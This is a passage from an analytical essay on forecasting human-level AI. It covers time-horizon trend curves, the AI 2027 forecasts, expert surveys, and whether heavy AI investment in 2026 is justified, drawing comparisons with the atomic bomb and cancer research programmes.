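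The table also assumes that the doublings continue at the same pace. Lifland thinks companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and researchers at recent rates for many more years. He therefore plots the horizon against "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by an allowance for better algorithms and data. On that view, horizons will grow more slowly in calendar time when spending levels off, unless AI systems are doing enough of the research by then to compensate.

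### Curves that bend upwards

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. Their forecasting model gave 45% weight to exponential growth in time horizons, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Lifland's later version gives about 90% to faster growth.

In the faster curves, each doubling takes a little less effort than the one before. The next table uses months instead of effective compute to keep the arithmetic simple, and assumes the first doubling takes four months.

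| Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time for seven doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 months | Never |
| 99% | 27 months | 33 years |
| 95% | 24 months | 6.7 years |
| 90% | 21 months | 3.3 years |

The last column is 4/(1 − r) months, where r is the ratio in the first column. One curve reaches infinity in 2029 and another in 2059, but after more than two years of data the curves would still be only a few months apart, and real measurements are too noisy to tell them apart reliably.

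The formula also omits the present horizon, so a model that could manage only one-second tasks today would become infinitely capable on the same day as one that could manage 16-hour tasks, if their first doublings took equally long. This is a serious objection to a forecast that is supposed to depend on how good the machines are now. A physicist who blogs as titotal made a similar criticism of the original *AI 2027* model in June 2025.

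Lifland bases the upward bend mainly on an argument rather than on the data. He argues that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. He set the amount of bend partly by asking himself how much harder it is to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from hundred-year to five-hundred-year ones, and gave some weight to fitting past results. He says the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape and people's wild disagreement about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

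His argument may well be right about "eventually", but it doesn't show that present methods will get us there. A curve that always reaches infinity effectively sets p to 1, so a forecaster who uses it has to correct for that afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo's co-author Brendan Halstead did this when he lowered the model's probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

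In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the starting point as well as the curve. He uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The period is short, and he has little data from Anthropic, which hadn't released the same detail.

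However, METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that progress was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and METR's finding concerns scores on well-specified tests. Naam and METR could both be right if machines are improving very quickly at tasks with clear answers and much more slowly at everything else.

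Lifland and his colleagues have tried to depend less on time horizons. Their preferred alternative is "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They subtract 1, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. After subtracting 1, the growth needed is from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028.

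The starting value matters a lot too. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, taken from a METR experiment, would put it in spring 2030. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo a similar date to the other two, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the post notes that its authors might have been unconsciously biased towards the answers they already believed.

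### Forecasts twenty years apart

In August 2026, a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, which means before March 2029. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, and Mother Jones quotes him as saying that it seems the "intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

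The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median year for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the experts' forecast implies very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

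Differences in definition explain little of the gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts. The Institute's definition requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo's requires it to match the very best experts, which is hardly easier. Comparing the panel's 2050 with the AI Futures dates for automated coding would be misleading, because automated coding concerns only software. But Lifland thinks AGI could follow automated coding within months or a year, so even this difference is small by his estimate.

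The forecasts also differ in their assumptions. Since August, AI Futures has based its dates on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stopping them. Regulation or a voluntary pause could add years, but it would take a very long pause to add twenty. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from disagreement about how far to trust the trends, and above all about whether AI that speeds up AI research will produce much faster progress. Separating these effects more precisely would require the panel's answers under the AI Futures assumptions.

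The near-term record favours people who trust the trends. Lifland and his colleagues graded *AI 2027* in August and found that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as it described. They were grading their own forecast, but the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The longer forecasts depend on the step from software to everything else, which this record doesn't test.

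Even people who share a model and its data disagree. The same reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not moved closer, and one of the authors replied that this was somewhat concerning. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors expected.

Hassabis's forecasts show how far a date can move without a theory. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in a later interview. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems. He admitted that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to pay attention.

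### Does no theory mean a long wait?

The lack of a theory is weak evidence for a long wait, because we wouldn't expect to have one by now even if present methods are sufficient for human-level intelligence. Theorists can't derive most of what neural networks already do, such as writing working programs. Suppose the chance of having no theory in 2026 is 95% if present methods are sufficient and 99% if they aren't. Then learning that there is no theory lowers the probability that they are sufficient from 60% to 59%.

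A low forecast needs its own supporting evidence. Lowering a forecast from 44% to 5% requires being almost certain that present methods will fail, and none of the attempted impossibility proofs justifies that. Someone in 2018 who expected nothing from language models without a theory would have failed to foresee nearly everything these models have done since.

For a related reason, the trends alone are not enough to make a forecast. A trend in time horizons mostly measures how fast present methods are improving at the kind of task METR can score. The chart up to 2026 could look the same even if those methods will eventually stall on long, messy work where nobody supplies the test of success. So the trend is better evidence about the date if present methods are sufficient than about whether they are. It does raise p somewhat, because each new ability is one that the methods might have failed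 to produce. The good record of extrapolation for prices doesn't help much, since it comes from products that people could already make.

The lack of a theory should widen the forecast. In the table of required horizons, the dates run from mid-2027 to spring 2034. A theory showing that a horizon of one working year was sufficient would narrow this to between summer 2028 and spring 2030, removing the earliest dates as well as the latest. People who urge caution about short timelines because nobody understands these systems should accept that the same ignorance makes it harder to rule out human-level machine intelligence next year.

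The lack of a theory widens forecasts more toward later dates, because AGI can't arrive earlier than now but can be delayed indefinitely. Someone at the AI Futures Project made a related point when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecasts. They replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if progress looked slower than expected, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

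Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He thinks it would be a clear mistake to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, and also a mistake to make a plan that fails if it takes longer. He notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

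### A theory might not give a date

Setting p to 1 in the original example still leaves a forecast of 70% by 2035, and that figure depends on money, chips and politics. Fusion and quantum computing have had good theories for decades, but forecasts of when they will become practical are still unreliable.

A favourable theory could even lead forecasters to expect a longer wait. Suppose someone proved that a certain way of training a network would produce human-level intelligence, but only with 10³⁵ operations, 200 million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach that size in about twelve years, but they would become unaffordable long before then unless computation became vastly cheaper. A forecaster who had expected AGI by 2030 would have to push the date back, even though the proof showed that present methods work.

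The twelve years come from the assumed growth rate, and the theory gives only the 10³⁵. Forecasting a date requires knowing both how much is needed and how quickly people will be able to supply it. Forecasters currently have reasonable estimates of how fast the supply is growing, but nobody has derived a figure for how much is needed.

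## How much should it change decisions to invest?

Unlike a forecaster, an investor can pay for a small part of the work, see how it goes, and then decide whether to pay for more. The lack of a theory should therefore affect how people invest as well as how much. The United States has run huge programmes to build the atomic bomb, which had a good theory behind it, and to cure cancer, which did not.

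### The bomb

In 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists, reviewed the prospects for an atomic bomb. They finished their *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941) in July. They had started "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make an effective bomb. They expected a factory that could supply three bombs a month to cost about £5 million.

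Nobody could test the bomb's main principle on a small scale, because uranium below the critical mass doesn't explode. The MAUD Committee had to rely on theory, and thought its estimate of the critical mass was very unlikely to be wrong enough to matter. But engineers could test parts of the factory, which would separate the uranium by passing a gas through very fine mesh again and again. The committee said the really large spending could wait until a 20-stage model had worked.

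The Americans were cautious too. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked for another review, partly to check the British results, according to the Department of Energy. On 9 October 1941 he described the project to President Roosevelt. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts that Roosevelt told him to find out quickly whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without asking again. In November an American committee put the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt gave a tentative go-ahead in January 1942. Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December, and Roosevelt approved the full programme later that month.

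The steps overlapped, though, because the Americans feared that Germany was ahead. In September 1942, before the reactor had run, the army chose a site in Tennessee for its factories, and it began building the plant that used the mesh before anyone had a good enough mesh. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had warned in September 1941 that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014).

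The separation plants cost about $1 billion, at least ten times the 1941 estimate. The theory justified confidence that a bomb would work, but it was a poor guide to the cost.

### Cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon said cancer should get the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December and authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, in time for the country's 200th birthday.

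Both of Nixon's examples had started with a theory of what would work, but nobody in 1971 knew what made a cell cancerous. A well-known remark likens the plan for curing cancer to landing on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Writers usually credit it to the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman, but the attribution is uncertain. Spiegelman worked on cancer himself, and the National Library of Medicine's *Additional Resources* lists papers he wrote in 1970 and 1971 on viruses that cause tumours. Newsweek's *The War Against Cancer* was hopeful about the plan, but said at the start that there was "no cure in sight".

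In the late 1940s Cornelius Rhoads, who ran cancer research at Memorial Hospital in New York, had already rejected the view that a cure had to wait for some great basic discovery. "I think we know enough to go ahead now," he said in Time's *Frontal Attack*. Mary Lasker, the philanthropist who campaigned hardest for the 1971 act, gave a simpler reason for spending. In an oral history at Columbia University, she called money "frozen energy that unfreezes itself when you pay people to work".

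For a long time, the programme fell short of the target Nixon had set. Fortune (2004) reported that, after adjusting for age, Americans were dying of cancer at about the same rate as in 1970. The rate had already peaked in 1991, and by 2022 it was about a third below that peak. Less smoking and earlier detection account for much of the fall, so not all of it is due to the research.

The programme did much better at finding the missing theory. Much of the money for tumour viruses went to looking for viruses that cause human cancer, and researchers found few. But in 1976 a team in San Francisco showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus was an altered copy of a gene that healthy cells carry, which changed how biologists understood cancer. Imatinib, a drug approved in 2001, blocks the product of a gene that researchers first found in a mouse tumour virus. It turned one usually fatal leukaemia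 into a condition people can live with for decades. The virus work also helped scientists identify HIV.

I think the critics were right that the moon landing was a poor comparison for curing cancer, but Lasker was right that Congress should fund the research. Without a theory, Congress had no good reason to expect a cure by any particular date, but it had good reason to pay people to find out how cancer works.

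### What a test is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 300 if its method works, and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance that it works is 0.3, an investor who commits now gets back 90 on average and so loses 10. Now suppose a test costing 10 would show beforehand whether the method works. She would then invest only if it does, which gives her a 0.3 chance of making 200. After the cost of the test, her average gain would be 0.3 × 200 − 10, or 50.

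For any probability p, committing now is worth 300p − 100 and testing first is worth 200p − 10.

| Chance that the method works | Commit now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −85 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 170 | 170 |

When p is 0.9, the test makes no difference, because the 10 it costs equals the average loss it prevents. The test becomes more valuable as p falls to one in three, where an investor without it would be indifferent between committing and walking away. Its value then declines, and below 0.05 the test isn't worth buying.

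The example leaves out rivals, who may take part of the market while the test is running. If the delay cuts the payoff from 300 to 240, testing first is worth 140p − 10. At p = 0.6 that is 74, so committing now, which is worth 80, is better. At p = 0.3 testing is still worth 32. The threat of a rival is therefore a good reason to skip the test only for an investor who is already fairly confident.

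Real tests can also give the wrong answer. If a test is right 80% of the time whether or not the method works, then at p = 0.3 the result is positive 38% of the time, and the method works in only 63% of those cases. This lowers the value of testing first from 50 to 24. If the test is right only 60% of the time, paying for it loses 2 on average.

A theory makes tests more reliable because it specifies what to measure. In 1939 physicists knew that a bomb could not work if fission released no neutrons, so an afternoon's experiment costing a few thousand dollars was very informative. Someone who sees an AI model pass a hard exam has no comparable way to work out what the result implies about human-level intelligence. So the lack of a theory gives investors in AI more reason to test before committing money, but it also makes the available tests less useful.

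The example also assumes that a failed project is worth nothing. Suppose the investor could still earn 60 by putting what was built to some other use. At p = 0.3, committing now is then worth 90 + 42 − 100 = 32, much closer to the 50 from testing first. If the other use would earn 86 or more, there is no reason to test. For AI, the earnings from the other use are whatever people will pay for models that fall short of human-level intelligence, and this amount matters more than anything else in the example.

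### The bill for 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Most of the money went on chips and data centres. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times as much as two years ago (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

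They are no longer paying for all of this out of earnings. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle to the four companies and finds that the five together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft brought in enough from its operations to cover its spending.

Revenue is also growing very fast. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the quarter, up 39%, according to Finance.ua's *Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value over AI*. Microsoft's took in $33.2 billion, up 48%, according to InternetUA's *Tech giants will spend $750 billion on AI despite slowing core business* (2026). Together they took in about $24 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, though both also sell many services unrelated to AI.

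Anthropic sells almost nothing except AI, so its figures are easier to interpret. Its revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.96 billion, 45 times as much. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

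Some of this money gets counted twice. Anthropic has agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google, which both own shares in it, so part of the growth in their cloud businesses comes from Anthropic's spending. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

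### What the money depends on

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and it was worth about $2 trillion when trading opened at $111.50. To sell shares, Anthropic had to publish its accounts and a list of risks, which it first did in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

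By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The near-term payments are more manageable, since Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at that rate, and held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. If the commitments fell evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about a third to match that, and by more to cover other expenses. Growth of that size would require much less than human-level intelligence, since revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone.

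Justifying the share price requires more. If investors will pay 25 times a company's yearly profit, a $2 trillion company has to earn $80 billion a year. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs about $270 billion in yearly revenue, which is four times Anthropic's current rate and slightly less than Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Investors can expect the company to reach that revenue without expecting AGI, though some are presumably also paying for the chance of it.

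According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the updated prospectus instead says that success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, and that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". It also warns that the spending "may not result in increased revenue or growth in our business". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights the related risk that slower growth could leave the company short of cash, because customers pay for what they use but many of the computing bills are fixed.

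In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. AI could build better AI without matching people at everything, but this plan is a much more speculative basis for a business than selling a coding assistant.

American law requires companies to list their risks in these documents, and the list helps protect them from lawsuits, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains. SpaceX warned in its filing that its plans for AI computing in orbit involved "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Such warnings help identify what a business depends on, but they are weak evidence of how worried its executives are.

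Present uses are hard to separate from future ones. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports, and models that anyone can download trail the leaders by only about four months. If the leading models stopped improving tomorrow, Claude would be as useful as before, but the free models would soon catch up and Anthropic would have to cut its prices. Prices for older levels of performance have already fallen this way. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a given quality fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.

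A stall would therefore hurt the companies that make models more than the people who use them. Data centre owners would be in between, because they could rent chips to whoever runs the cheap models. But chips wear out or go out of date within several years, so the owners need enough paying customers soon.

Investments that pay off only if human-level intelligence is built seem to be a minority of the total. They include capacity that makes sense only if machines take over most office work, and the part of a share price that no ordinary software business could justify. Nobody publishes how much investment falls into this group, and companies may not know their own share.

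### Critics and believers

According to R&D World, Gary Marcus said in an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. He was right about the size, since the four companies alone will spend most of a trillion dollars this year. But much of that money could still earn something if AGI is far away, so not all of it depends on that premise.

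In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus argues that even the builders have lost faith in scaling alone. He quotes Altman's bet that someone will find a new neural network design that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the previous design. Marcus concludes that the data centres make no sense. I don't think that follows, because the present design could be good enough even if a better one exists. A better design might also increase demand for data centres, since transformers led companies to buy far more chips than earlier designs had.

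IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, makes an argument that depends much less on AGI. In an interview with The Verge in late 2025, he estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion and that companies had announced plans for around 100 gigawatts, or $8 trillion in total. He reckoned that the interest alone would take about $800 billion of profit a year, which he saw no way of earning. That implies an interest rate of 10%. At 5%, the interest would still be $400 billion a year. But companies often drop plans they have announced, and the four giants would need about 11 years to spend $8 trillion at this year's rate.

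Krishna also put the chance that current technology will reach AGI at no more than 1%. In the staged example, an investor who believed that wouldn't even pay for the test, because doing so would lose 8 on average. None of the attempted impossibility proofs justifies a figure that low.

Investors who support the spending point mainly to revenue. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), thinks the market is moving from buying "compute at any cost" to judging companies by results, and expects Anthropic to do well. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. That is true, but critics doubt that usage will keep growing that fast. Morningstar valued Anthropic's shares at $92, well below where they opened.

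Fund managers are more nervous than customers. In Bank of America's November survey, which PYMNTS cites, 52% of managers expected at least one of the companies that run the biggest data centres to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Between May and July of the same year, PYMNTS asked 180 technology executives at large American companies about their AI budgets, and none planned a cut. Customers' plans are better evidence about present uses of AI than fund managers' guesses, but the executives answered months earlier, and many expected to wait years for a payoff.

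The companies can still slow down, so their spending is more like the staged example than it appears from the totals. They revise their plans every quarter, and Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts. It has promised to pay for others whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic gets scarce chips ahead of rivals this way, but it gives up the freedom to stop if the next few models disappoint.

### Paying for other methods

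Some investors are backing researchers who think the present methods won't be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several of them. Yann LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which is working on systems that learn how the world behaves by watching it and then use that knowledge to plan. These systems predict a compressed summary that leaves out unimportant detail, rather than every pixel or word. A robot running an early version, which LeCun's group built at Meta, moved objects it had never seen before. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, says the field has returned to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

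Their case is partly that machines need far more experience than people do to learn. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. But Transformer also points out that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and that language models might reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready.

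These projects are a cheap way to prepare in case present methods stall. Even $10 billion for them would be less than 2% of what the four big companies are spending this year. They could also produce the understanding that is missing, as the study of tumour viruses did.

The managers of the atomic bomb project hedged in a similar way. By early 1942 they were paying for three methods of separating uranium isotopes and for plutonium production, because they didn't know which would work in time. One of the separation methods, the centrifuge, contributed nothing to the wartime bombs. But their theory predicted that enough fissile material would explode, however they obtained it. People who fund several approaches to AGI have no such assurance that any of them will be enough.
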